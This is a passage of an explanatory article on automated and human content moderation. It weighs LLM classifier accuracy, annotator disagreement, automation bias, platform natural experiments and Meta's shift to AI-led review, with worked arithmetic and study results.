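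The models did worse in languages other than English, though Levi and colleagues give no scores by language. All six wrongly classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as being about drugs, alcohol or tobacco. Two models made the same mistake in English, with a video called "grass dealer" about a lawn care company. People also made mistakes. One reviewer did not count a clip of a fictional serial killer as violent content, while all six models did.

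In an academic study, Majumdar and colleagues compared newer models with Bluesky's live moderation system, which combines software and human moderators. On random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 caught 67% of the harmful posts, and 55% of the posts it flagged were harmful. Bluesky caught only 12% of the harmful posts but made no wrongful flags. The F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.60 for Gemini and 0.22 for Bluesky.

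These percentages are based on very few posts. They are consistent with a set of 24 harmful posts, of which Gemini caught 16 and Bluesky caught 3, and with Gemini also flagging 13 harmless posts. But the full sample of 1,000 posts contained 27 harmful ones, and Bluesky had labelled 6. If Bluesky caught the three harmful posts missing from the comparison, its F1 score on the full sample would be 0.36. Gemini would still be ahead, but by much less.

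Gemini would have removed almost as many harmless posts as harmful ones, so, like the Twitter classifiers, it is better suited to sorting posts for people to review than to removing them. Running either commercial model, Gemini 3.5 or GPT-5.6, on all 4,000 posts cost $17 to $63, or about 0.4 to 1.6 cents per post. At that price, checking every post on Facebook and Instagram would cost roughly $5 billion to $19 billion a year, compared with the earlier estimate of $240 billion for human review. Gemma 4, which a platform could run on its own computers, scored 0.52, not far behind Gemini.

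### Accurate according to whom?

Measuring accuracy requires correct labels, which people have to supply. This is easy for a known file, because two careful people will agree on whether two images are the same. Insults are harder to label. The annotators in the Bluesky study agreed well on whether posts were safe, with a *kappa* of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But when two of them judged whether Gemma or Qwen had made the better decision on posts where the models disagreed, their kappa was only 0.27. For example, Gemma labelled a crude insult that mentioned Christ as intolerant, and Qwen labelled it as rude. One annotator accepted both labels, and the other accepted only Gemma's.

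Suppose two experienced moderators, Ana and Ben, judge the same 1,000 posts and disagree on 100 of them. If Ana's verdicts are the answer key, Ben is 90% accurate. A model that agrees with Ana on 930 posts is 93% accurate and seems better than a human moderator. If Ben's verdicts are the key, the same model could score anywhere from 83% to 97%, depending on which 70 posts it and Ana judged differently. At 83%, it would seem worse than a human moderator.

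A majority vote makes the answer key less dependent on one person, but it still treats a post that divided the voters two to one as if the answer were certain. The key also depends on who votes. Aviv Barnoy found that a platform's AI, its professional moderators and its registered users applied different thresholds when judging the same real comments, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Who should moderate ‘toxic’ online content*. A model that matches the professionals perfectly would therefore still make decisions that many users consider mistakes.

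Two models can also have the same accuracy but make different mistakes, which a platform that measures only accuracy would miss. The University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told six language models to moderate hateful text and memes from the viewpoint of people with various political beliefs. Overall accuracy barely changed, but precision and recall shifted in line with the assigned ideology.

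Tao Huang argues in *Content Moderation by LLM* (2024) that accuracy is the wrong standard for hard cases, because people may hardly agree on the correct decision. In Huang's view, such a decision is legitimate if the platform gives good reasons and lets the user take part in the process. Language models would then be most useful for separating easy cases from hard ones and for explaining decisions.

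Huang is right that a percentage can't settle a hard case, but platforms still need to know how consistently they apply their own rules. They can measure this if they say whose judgement they treat as correct. The bulk reviewer who wanted to remove the Pakistani parliament speech was wrong by the standard of Meta's policy experts. Meta's finding that its models make fewer mistakes than its reviewers likewise means little until the company explains who decided what counted as a mistake.

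## What does adding a human reviewer change?

If a reviewer's only job were to judge posts correctly, a platform could drop its reviewers as soon as its software made fewer mistakes than they do. But people can have other jobs in an automated process, and some of these have little to do with accuracy. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine purposes that lawmakers may have in mind when they insist on a person. On a platform, they might look like this:

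| Purpose | What the person would do |
|---|---|
| Correction | Restore a news report that software mistook for propaganda |
| Resilience | Switch off a filter that has started removing harmless posts |
| Justification | Explain why a post broke the rule |
| Dignity | Give the user a hearing by another human being |
| Accountability | Carry the liability or the blame |
| Standing in | Serve as proof that a check took place, or represent human values |
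| Friction | Slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job that software would otherwise take |
| Interface | Help users deal with the system |

Lawmakers rarely specify which of these purposes a human reviewer should serve, and Crootof and colleagues argue that nobody can then tell whether the reviewer is doing any good. The purposes can also conflict. A reviewer who spends ten minutes hearing a user out may respect that user's dignity, but will correct fewer mistakes in a day.

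A moderation system can remain bad even when human reviewers correct many of its mistakes. In Michigan, a program called MIDAS accused people of unemployment fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. An audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong. Where a person had reviewed the accusation, 44% were still wrong. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the gap is only a rough measure of the effect of review.

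### Which purposes suit moderation?

Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman apply a shorter version of the list to content moderation in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), an essay on Verfassungsblog. They call saving jobs a very bad reason for human review, because moderators do stressful work for poor pay. They also doubt that a user's dignity is served when a badly treated worker on the other side of the world glances at the post. Accountability matters less to them because EU law already regulates when platforms are liable. The remaining reasons for human review are to improve the system and to justify its decisions in a way that users can understand.

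Griffin and Stallman would rather improve the system by having well-trained experts study representative samples of decisions than by having moderators look briefly at every complaint. Suppose software makes a million removals a month and 5% of them are wrong. Experts who check 1,000 at random will find about 50 mistakes, and can estimate the error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. If many of the 50 are news reports, engineers can fix the problem for everyone who posts news in future.

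But the other 49,950 wrongly removed posts stay down unless the platform runs the corrected software over its old removals or someone reviews them individually. Sampling is a good way to improve a system, but it is unlikely to help any particular user. Griffin and Stallman partly accept this, since they want nearly everyone who loses an account to be able to reach a person.

Their shorter list leaves out resilience and friction, both of which matter on a platform. A person whose job was to stop a failing system could have removed the Colombian cartoon from Meta's bank of banned images before the case reached the Oversight Board. Friction can help or harm, because the same kind of delay that kept the Pakistani speech online would give footage of an attack a larger audience.

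Accountability can also fall on the wrong person, a problem that Griffin and Stallman do not discuss. Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. The display that showed which station was steering used such small type that neither helmsman noticed the wrong station was in control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, while nobody responsible for the technology faced any known consequences. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* warns against this kind of scapegoating, because the failures are often out of the person's control. A moderator who has 40 seconds to confirm a removal could similarly be blamed for a classifier's mistake.

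Adding a human reviewer can also create new legal duties, which gives companies a reason not to add one. Crootof and colleagues cite the claim that YouTube automates copyright takedowns partly because a human reviewer would have to consider fair use, the American exception to copyright for uses such as criticism and parody.

### Why reviewers miss the software's mistakes

Reviewers can correct the software's mistakes only if they notice them. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. A moderator may remove a harmless post because the software flagged it, or overlook a violation because the software did not flag it.

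Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that this makes most legal requirements for oversight ineffective. If a law restricts only "solely" automated decisions, an agency can avoid it by adding someone who approves everything. Giving that person real discretion often doesn't help either. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges regularly overrule tools that estimate a defendant's risk, but often to detain people whose scores favored release. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

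Some policies require "meaningful" oversight by people who understand the system and weigh all the evidence. Green argues that automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check the machine, and that explanations can make people trust bad advice more. Requiring such oversight can do harm, because the supposed safeguard makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. It also shifts responsibility from the leaders who chose the system to frontline staff with little power over it.

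Green's evidence comes mostly from courts, policing and laboratory tasks, and people may not defer equally in every setting. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all gave experts tasks that fit their work. Like those experts, content moderators know their rules well, but they are also under pressure to finish quickly, as online workers are.

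Small amounts of extra effort can also make people less willing to disagree with an AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a randomised experiment, 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that AI had extracted from company reports, and they corrected the figures less often when a correction took extra work. This suggests that moderators will approve more removals, whatever the quality of those removals, if approving takes one click but overruling requires a written reason.

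### When a second opinion makes things worse

A reviewer can also do damage by overruling correct decisions. Let *e* be the share of the software's removals that are wrong, *c* the share of those mistakes that the reviewer catches, and *w* the share of correct removals that the reviewer wrongly reverses. The share of wrong outcomes after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

Review reduces the number of errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*, where *e* is the software's error rate, *c* is the share of its mistakes that the reviewer catches, and *w* is the share of correct removals that the reviewer wrongly reverses. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of the mistakes and wrongly reverses 5% of the correct removals. If the software is wrong 20% of the time, review lowers the error rate to 12%. If the software is wrong only 2% of the time, the same reviewer raises the error rate to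 5.7%. Review leaves the error rate unchanged when the software is wrong about 7.7% of the time.

This calculation counts both kinds of error equally. If a wrongful removal is twice as bad as a missed violation, the break-even point falls to 4%. Either way, reviewers must improve as the software does to remain useful, so a reviewer who helped last year may now make decisions worse even if their accuracy hasn't changed. A platform can check this by adding posts with known answers to the queue and measuring *c* and *w*.

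The same problem appears in many other fields. A meta-analysis cited in *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of people and AI perform worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

### Showing reviewers what they overlooked

Guo and colleagues tested whether this depends on the kind of help people get. They asked 232 online participants to judge whether conversations between people and chatbots were toxic. Everyone saw a recommendation based on the ratings of one demographic group. The researchers counted the majority view of all the raters as the correct answer. Each participant judged 28 conversations, seven with each kind of help.

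| Help in addition to the recommendation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| Features of the text linked to toxicity in general | 48.0% |
| A strong model's prediction | 48.2% |
| Evidence that the recommendation had not taken into account | 60.9% |

The evidence in the last row came from a language model. Guo and colleagues trained the model by rewarding it for pointing out features of a conversation only if they would improve a decision beyond what the recommendation alone made possible. The gain was about 11 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the accuracy was 56.7% to 65.1%.

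The strong model's prediction contained the most useful information, so participants would probably have done better by copying it. Instead they ignored good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias. Telling a reviewer what the software concluded may therefore be less useful than showing them something they missed. The participants weren't professional moderators, though, and without the right help they did no better than chance.

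*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) reports a pilot on a live review queue at Google that supports the same conclusion. PaLM 2, an older language model, highlighted the words in a post that suggested a violation. Over two weeks and more than 500 items, the reviewers' recall was 9 percentage points higher than in the previous two weeks, and their precision was 11 points higher. They took about as long as before. These are large gains for such a simple aid, but the comparison was not randomised and covered only reviewers who had chosen to use the feature. The posts may also have been easier during the pilot.

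### Explanations and speed

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the few experiments with professional moderators. Twenty-five Snapchat moderators each judged 2,400 English posts, in three sets of 800. In one set they saw only the post. In another they also saw the rule it supposedly broke, and in the third they saw coloured tags on the words that made it hateful, marking, for example, the target and the dehumanising comparison.

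The general rule made no difference to the moderators' speed. The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average time. A moderator who reviews 700 posts in a shift would save about 16 minutes. With the tags, 36% of the moderators got significantly faster and 12% got slower. Most moderators ignored the general rule or read it only when in doubt, while 60% used the tags consistently.

The moderators' accuracy did not change significantly, either overall or when Calabrese and colleagues looked only at harmless posts or only at hateful posts with deliberately wrong explanations. This is some evidence against automation bias among experienced moderators, at least in a test where they knew that researchers were timing them.

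This is probably the best result such tags could have achieved at the time, because people wrote the explanations and 80% of the posts had a correct one. The best published model for generating such explanations had an F1 score of only 53%. Today's language models may do much better, but a platform would have to test whether moderators still catch the errors when the explanations are fluent and usually right.

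### Deciding in advance when to trust the software

People can also use their judgement before the software handles any posts. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 online workers to choose keywords that marked where a model was trustworthy. The system reported a comment only if it contained a keyword and the model predicted that it was toxic. A comparison group wrote ordinary keyword rules, which reported every comment containing a keyword.

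The word "you" shows why combining a keyword rule with the model can work. A rule that reported every comment containing "you" would be useless on its own, but the model was good at telling personal attacks from harmless uses of the word, so "you" was a productive keyword in the combination.

Lai and colleagues randomly assigned participants to comments from Wikipedia, which resembled the model's training data, or from Reddit, which did not. On both sites, combining the model with participants' keywords was more precise than using the model alone. The combination also beat ordinary keyword rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, where the model was much weaker. One version did worse than ordinary rules on Reddit, apparently because a list of the model's most common keywords led people to choose swear words that Reddit users also use harmlessly.

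This approach takes far less labour than reviewing every post, and the person's judgement still affects each decision. But participants wrote only about ten rules each, and the system took no action on comments outside those rules. The improvement in precision therefore doesn't show how much toxic content the system missed. Someone would also have to recheck the keywords whenever the model or the community's slang changed.

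### Work saved and work created

Reddit's volunteer moderators have long written such rules for AutoModerator, a bot that each community can configure to delete or report matching comments. In a 2019 study summarised by Lai and colleagues, Jhaver and colleagues interviewed 16 moderators about the bot. It made moderation more efficient, but it also changed the job. Moderators needed ways to check how their rules were performing, and the bot could create unnecessary work. When a filter catches an innocent word such as "entrenched", someone has to notice the mistake, restore the comment and rewrite the rule.

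Semi-automated systems are especially likely to create work, because a person has to review every flag. Lai and colleagues let a version of their model report comments to the moderators of a Reddit community. The moderators asked them to shut it down because so many of the reports were wrong.

Software saves more work when it removes items from the queue. About 90% of the user reports in Google's queue concerned posts that broke no rule. In a 30-day trial on 2,700 items, PaLM 2 could have dismissed 41.5% of them while keeping 95.1% of the violations in the queue. Out of 1,000 reports with 100 violations, reviewers would have 415 fewer reports to check and would miss about five violations. Violations would make up roughly 16% of the remaining queue instead of 10%.

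For those five reports, however, the software would have made the final decision, and no reviewer would know. Automating part of a job can also make the rest harder and let people's skills decline, as Green points out, and a moderator who sees only doubtful cases gets little practice with clear ones.

### Whom reviewers look at

Algorithmic flags can change how fairly people treat different users, even if a person makes every decision. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (Nathan TeBlunthuis, Benjamin Mako Hill and Aaron Halfaker, 2021) examines this on Wikipedia. Volunteers who patrol recent edits can see whether an editor has an account or a profile page, and may treat the lack of either as a warning sign. They may then scrutinise newcomers and unregistered users too closely while overlooking damage by established editors.

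Wikipedia also offered its volunteers a tool that flagged an edit when a model's damage score for it passed a threshold. Edits just above and just below a threshold are nearly alike, so the researchers could attribute a jump in reverts there to the flag. They found that volunteers reverted flagged edits more often, and that the increase was greatest for edits by established editors with good reputations. The flags drew attention to edits that volunteers would otherwise have trusted because of who made them.

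Part of that increase could be automation bias, since the flag affected decisions about edits of almost the same quality. But other editors undid reverts of flagged edits less often, which suggests that the extra reverts were not simply careless. Whether flags make moderation fairer elsewhere depends on the scores, because a model biased against newcomers would give reviewers another reason to distrust newcomers. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker caution that the relationship between flags and fairness is complex.

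### Do users want a person?

Users might accept decisions more readily if they know a person was involved, even if that person corrects very little. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), Pan and colleagues showed American Facebook users moderation decisions attributed at random to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants considered the expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries, but whether they agreed with the decision affected their judgments more than who had supposedly made it.

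Other experiments found no general preference for human moderators. *Common Sense or Censorship* (Gonçalves et al., 2021) surveyed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal about the removal of hateful or profane comments. Participants considered algorithmic moderation more transparent than human moderation, especially when they received no explanation. Referring them to the platform's general guidelines made the outcome seem less fair.

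*When AI Moderates Online Content* (Molina and Sundar, 2022) reports an experiment with 676 people in which users trusted AI as much as human moderators. Their trust depended on which beliefs about machines came to mind. Letting users give feedback to the system increased trust by giving them a sense of control, so part of what people value in human review may be the chance to respond.

Platforms will find it hard to measure the effect of human review from their own data, because users' reactions also depend on whether they agree with the outcome. If a company adds human appeals and finds that users who appealed are more satisfied, many of them may just be pleased to have their posts back, whether a person or software restored them. Pan and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the supposed decision-maker independently of the decision. Their result suggests that a reviewer who upholds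 a removal will do little to persuade a user who still thinks it was wrong.

These participants were judging examples in a survey, and people might care more about being heard by a person if they had lost an account they depended on for income. A survey also can't settle the argument from dignity, because if people deserve a hearing before they lose something important, they deserve it even if they would have trusted the machine.

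### When a reviewer adds something

Reviewers need enough time to form their own view, as the specialists who finally cleared the Pakistani speech had. The review also has to come early enough to make a difference. Verfassungsblog (2025) questions whether review after an automated removal can repair the harm already done. A candidate, for example, gains very little if a removed post is restored the day after an election.

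Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the software, but Green's examples of judges and police show that this isn't sufficient. That authority is more useful when disagreeing takes no more effort than agreeing. Reviewers also need a way to correct the system itself. If they can restore one copy of a wrongly banned image but can't remove the image from the bank of banned images, the system will make the same mistake with the next copy.

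Above all, the reviewer has to bring knowledge or notice details that the software misses. PaLM 2 and Google's human raters disagreed on 7.4% of the 80,000 comments they both judged. The researchers looked at 400 of these disagreements and sided with the raters in 192 and the model in 169, but lacked the context to decide the other 39. The model caught a Nazi code, 88 after a thumbs-up emoji, that a rater had apparently missed, but it missed a probable slur in another comment. The researchers were not trained in the policies, so the exact split is uncertain, but the raters and the model clearly made different mistakes.

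The reviewer and the software can catch each other's mistakes only if the reviewer judges the post independently, which is easier before seeing the software's verdict. It also helps if the reviewer has more information than the software. Participants in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) warned that moderation models need to understand cultural context and coded language. A reviewer who speaks the dialect, can read the whole thread and can ask the user what they meant has a good chance of correcting a model that had only the post. That chance is probably not good if the reviewer sees the same post in translation, with the model's verdict beside it and 40 seconds to decide.

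## What happened when platforms changed the mix?

Experiments on reviewers usually test one tool on one task. When a platform loses its software for a week or sends its reviewers home, the degree of automation changes for a huge number of real decisions at once. These episodes are the closest thing to a live test, but few of them isolate the effect of automation, because companies tend to change their rules, thresholds or staffing at the same time.

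### Wikipedia without its bot

ClueBot NG, the program that reverts vandalism on Wikipedia, went offline four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used the outages as natural experiments. Without the bot, the overall time to revert an edit almost doubled. A smaller share of the edits made during the outages were reverted quickly, but other editors and tools eventually reverted what the bot would have.

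The four outages are an unusually clean test because nobody changed the rules on vandalism or recruited extra volunteers in response, and a chance surge in vandalism is unlikely to explain the same pattern each time. The results suggest that the bot mainly added speed. If an article gets 600 views an hour, a bad edit that stays up for 20 minutes instead of 10 gets 100 more views.

Late correction is more useful on Wikipedia than on a social network. People read an encyclopedia article for years, so a late revert still protects most of its readers, whereas a post may have reached most of its audience within a day. Time to revert also doesn't measure the bot's mistakes. If ClueBot NG still wrongly reverted about 0.1% of good edits, the rate its operators had aimed for in late 2010, it made roughly 36 such mistakes a day, and each week offline prevented about 250.

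### When the reviewers went home

In March 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic produced the opposite experiment. YouTube and Facebook sent most of their reviewers home and relied more on software.

YouTube normally has people check much of what its software flags, and these reviewers clear millions of videos each quarter. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the choice the company faced when fewer reviewers were available. It could limit removals to what the remaining reviewers could handle, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos up, or it could let the software remove more by itself and accept more wrongful removals. YouTube chose the second option. The figures below, for the quarters before and after the change, come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020).

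| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Comments removed | 694 million | 2.1 billion |

(The first figure may be too high. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million, which fits better with YouTube's statement that removals more than doubled.)

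The extra removals seem to have been much less accurate than the usual ones. YouTube received 159,000 more appeals than in the previous quarter and reinstated 120,000 more videos. If the appeals it would have received anyway succeeded at the old rate, about three quarters of the additional appeals succeeded.

Reinstated videos were still only 1.4% of all removals, but that is a minimum for the share removed wrongly, because fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal. YouTube had also stopped giving most channels a strike (a formal penalty) for removals that no person had reviewed, so some users had less reason to appeal. It put extra staff on appeals too, which may have raised the number that succeeded within the quarter.

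The figures also don't isolate the effect of losing reviewers, because YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy in violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. With its earlier level of caution, it would have removed fewer videos and made fewer mistakes. By September 2020, YouTube was bringing reviewers back. According to Tubefilter, Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, acknowledged that the machines had been less precise than people.

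Some of Facebook's figures rose and others fell. It acted on 22.5 million pieces of hate speech in the second quarter of 2020, up from 9.6 million in the first. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Guy Rosen (2020), its vice president of integrity, credited better detection and more automation in several languages, including English, Spanish and Burmese. Some of that expansion had begun before the reviewers left, so the rise wasn't due only to their absence.

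Facebook acted on fewer posts about suicide and self-injury because it relied heavily on people to review them. Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020) explains that reviewers couldn't look at such graphic material at home. On Facebook itself, the number of posts acted on fell from 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 to 911,000 in the second, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020). But it had already fallen from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019, and reviewers were at work until March, so something else must have contributed to the decline.

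Instagram's figures give a clearer comparison. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020) reports that Instagram acted on 277,400 such posts in the second quarter and 1.3 million in the third, when more reviewers were back. Action against child nudity and sexual exploitation on Instagram also roughly doubled, from 481,000 to 1.0 million. Facebook improved its software over the same months, so the returning reviewers may not account for all of the increase.

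The two companies' results fit the earlier distinction between a person who must approve an action and one who can only stop it. Losing reviewers meant fewer removals where a person had to approve them, and more wrongful removals where software could act alone.

Facebook can't show how many mistakes it made that spring because it offered very few formal appeals. It also couldn't estimate how often users saw nudity or graphic violence, because it had prioritized removing content over measuring it. Cutting human review therefore made it harder for the company to measure the effects of doing so.

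### What automatic deletion does to later behaviour

A platform's choice of threshold may also affect what people write next. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) examined this in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, using 412 million public English-language comments that American adults wrote on Facebook between June and August 2022. Justin Cheng worked at Meta.

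Facebook's classifier for violence and incitement had two thresholds. Above the lower one, Facebook hid a comment unless people chose to show all comments. Above the higher one, Facebook deleted the comment and warned its author, and repeat offenders also couldn't post for a day. Comments just below and just above the higher threshold are almost the same, but those above it are much more likely to be deleted. Comparing what happened after each, a method called *regression discontinuity*, therefore comes close to a randomised experiment.

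The design was "fuzzy" because the threshold didn't settle every case. User reports could bring down a comment with a lower score, and other systems could protect one with a higher score. The researchers therefore divided one jump by another:

effect of deletion = jump in later violations at the threshold / jump in the share of comments deleted there.

Suppose crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points, and authors just above it commit 0.06 fewer violations on average in the following week. The effect of deletion is then 0.06 / 0.5, or 0.12 fewer violations per author. The table shows the main results, with 95% intervals in brackets. "Short threads" had 20 or fewer comments when the comment in question was posted.

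| Outcome | Average just below the threshold | Change caused by deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Later violations in short threads | 1.5 | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) |
| Later comments in short threads | 27.7 | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) |
| First-time offenders' violations over 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
| First-time offenders' comments over 7 days | 13 | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) |

Deletion roughly halved first-time offenders' violations in the following week. They also posted about a third fewer comments, but that explains only part of the drop. Other people in short threads also broke the rules less, probably because they had less to react to. Fear of punishment can't explain their change, since Facebook gave them no sign that it had deleted anything. The researchers found no significant effect in longer threads, or from hiding comments instead of deleting them.

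Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the drop in violations lasted but that people gradually returned to commenting. The lasting drop in violations is well supported, since first-time offenders still had 0.19 fewer over 28 days. The return to commenting is less certain. The estimate was only 2.0 fewer comments over 28 days, but the interval runs from 10.1 fewer to 6.1 more, which is also consistent with a lasting fall in commenting.

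The study counts a violation only if Facebook hid or deleted the comment. Someone who learned to phrase threats so that the software missed them would look reformed. It also compares deletion with hiding rather than with doing nothing, which may understate the effect of deletion, and it doesn't compare software with human moderators. (A study of volunteer moderators on Reddit found similar effects.)

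Still, the result matters for weighing missed violations against wrongful removals when setting thresholds. If deleting one violation prevents others, missing it does more harm than that comment alone. But some comments near the threshold broke no rule, and the people who wrote them may also have posted less after a deletion, so a wrongful removal may suppress more than that one comment.

### Meta automates less

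In January 2025, Meta announced that it would cut back automated enforcement because it was removing too much content by mistake. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two out of every ten may have broken no rule, excluding its actions against mass spam. Even at two million removals a day, that would mean 200,000 to 400,000 mistakes daily.

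Meta switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. For less serious violations, it relied more on users to report a post first. It also loosened its rules on hate speech and began testing Community Notes, which let users add context to misleading posts, so the results can't be attributed to automation alone.

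Meta reported half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and over 75% fewer by the summer, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). This sounds like a great gain in accuracy, but a company that removes less will also make fewer mistakes, as Social Media Today pointed out. Some rough arithmetic suggests that this was a large part of it:

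- In December 2024, between 10% and 20% of removals were mistakes. Take 15%.
- In the third quarter of 2025, about 10% of removals on Facebook were mistakes.
- With the same number of removals, going from 15% to 10% cuts mistakes by a third.
- To cut them by 75%, Meta would also have to make over 60% fewer removals.

The calculation mixes American and worldwide figures, so 60% isn't an estimate of what happened. Meta did confirm that it acted on less content in many policy areas, and that users appealed less and had less content restored.

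The other side of the trade-off is how much harmful content people saw. Meta measures this as *prevalence*, the share of all content views that are of rule-breaking posts. Prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation, but it changed for violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Period | Views of violent and graphic content per 10,000 | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
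| October–December 2024 | 6–7 | |
| January–March 2025 | about 9 | People shared more of it, and Meta was reducing mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 19–20 | Largely a change in how reviewers label the samples |
| October–December 2025 | 15–16 | Adjustments to detection software |
| April–June 2026 | 20–21 | Real-world events |

The figure roughly tripled in 18 months, but the explanations differ too much for the table to show how much of the rise came from automating less. The best evidence for a trade-off is Meta's admission that this content became more common in the second quarter of 2025 because of changes made to reduce mistakes. Meta had little reason to invent that explanation, and it then took steps to reverse the increase.

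Prevalence can't show what happened to hate speech after a platform changed how much of its moderation was automated, because it counts only posts that break the rules. If the platform also loosens its rules, a hostile post can drop out of the count even though just as many people see it.

Since late 2025, Meta has also published its worldwide precision. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives figures of over 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, and around 91% and 92% by mid-2026. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates these figures by having people re-judge a sample of removals. The sample covers most but not all enforcement actions. An average can also hide brief failures. Meta reported in March 2026 that a bug in late 2025 had more than doubled wrongful removals for a very short period.

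### Meta hands review to language models

Meta had been testing language models on its rules since at least early 2025. In March 2026, it announced in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside firms for moderation. Those firms include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In the same announcement, Meta promised to move to "AI-first enforcement" only when the technology had consistently beaten its existing systems in all tests. People would still make the final decisions on appeals over disabled accounts and on reports to the police.

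In early results, one system caught more than twice as much sexual solicitation by adults as the review teams did, and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Meta also said that its new systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier coverage was about 80 languages.

Meta selected these examples and did not say how many posts it tested, in which languages, or who decided what counted as a mistake. It did say that it compares each model with its most experienced reviewers, which would be a demanding standard. But the "60% fewer mistakes" figure covers one type of content, so it can't be used to judge how the same model handles satire or war reporting. The Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad and colleagues, urged Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform across cultures and conflict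 zones.

By June 2026, language models were handling about half of Meta's review tasks, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). The Decoder dates this to 2025, but the later date fits better with Meta's own statements, since in December 2025 it still described the transition as something for the coming years. Hutchinson applies the 90% target for the end of 2026 to all content review, while The Decoder limits it to some types of content. In both accounts the target concerns review tasks, so despite Hutchinson's headline, it doesn't imply that Meta will dismiss 90% of its reviewers.

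Reviews also include posts that stay up, so half of all reviews is not half of all removals. By May 2025, Meta was already using language models to take posts that were very probably harmless out of the review queue. If much of the replaced work is clearing such posts, the main risk is missed violations rather than wrongful removals.

Meta later reported an overall test result, in which the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the models would remove 990 posts correctly and 87 wrongly, raising precision modestly from 90% to about 92%. If Meta then used the cheaper models to check twice as many posts, wrongful removals would rise to 174, so more users could lose posts by mistake even though each removal was more likely to be correct.

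The average could also hide a decline for some users. If the models made 20% fewer mistakes than people on 90% of the test posts but 50% more on the other 10%, perhaps those in less common languages, they would still make 13% fewer overall, assuming people err equally often on both groups.

Meta also changed models along the way, first using Google's Gemini and then telling staff to switch to its own Muse Spark, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta hasn't said which model produced the 13%. Both models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions, and Meta will need new decisions from reviewers if rules and slang keep changing.

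Precision rose slightly in the first half of 2026. This counts in Meta's favour, because precision should have fallen if language models had made moderation drastically worse. Meta also credits the models with a drop in views of nudity on Facebook, from 10–11 per 10,000 to 7–8. But Meta had announced that AI would start helping to measure prevalence in the same set of reports, so part of the drop could come from the new way of measuring.

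### What users and employees report

In July 2026, the New York Times described people who had lost accounts to wrongful bans. One was Camille Hanson, whose English-teaching business, run from Portugal, had nearly a million followers, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026). Meta accused her of fraud and deception, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she couldn't ask for another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have a person review appeals.

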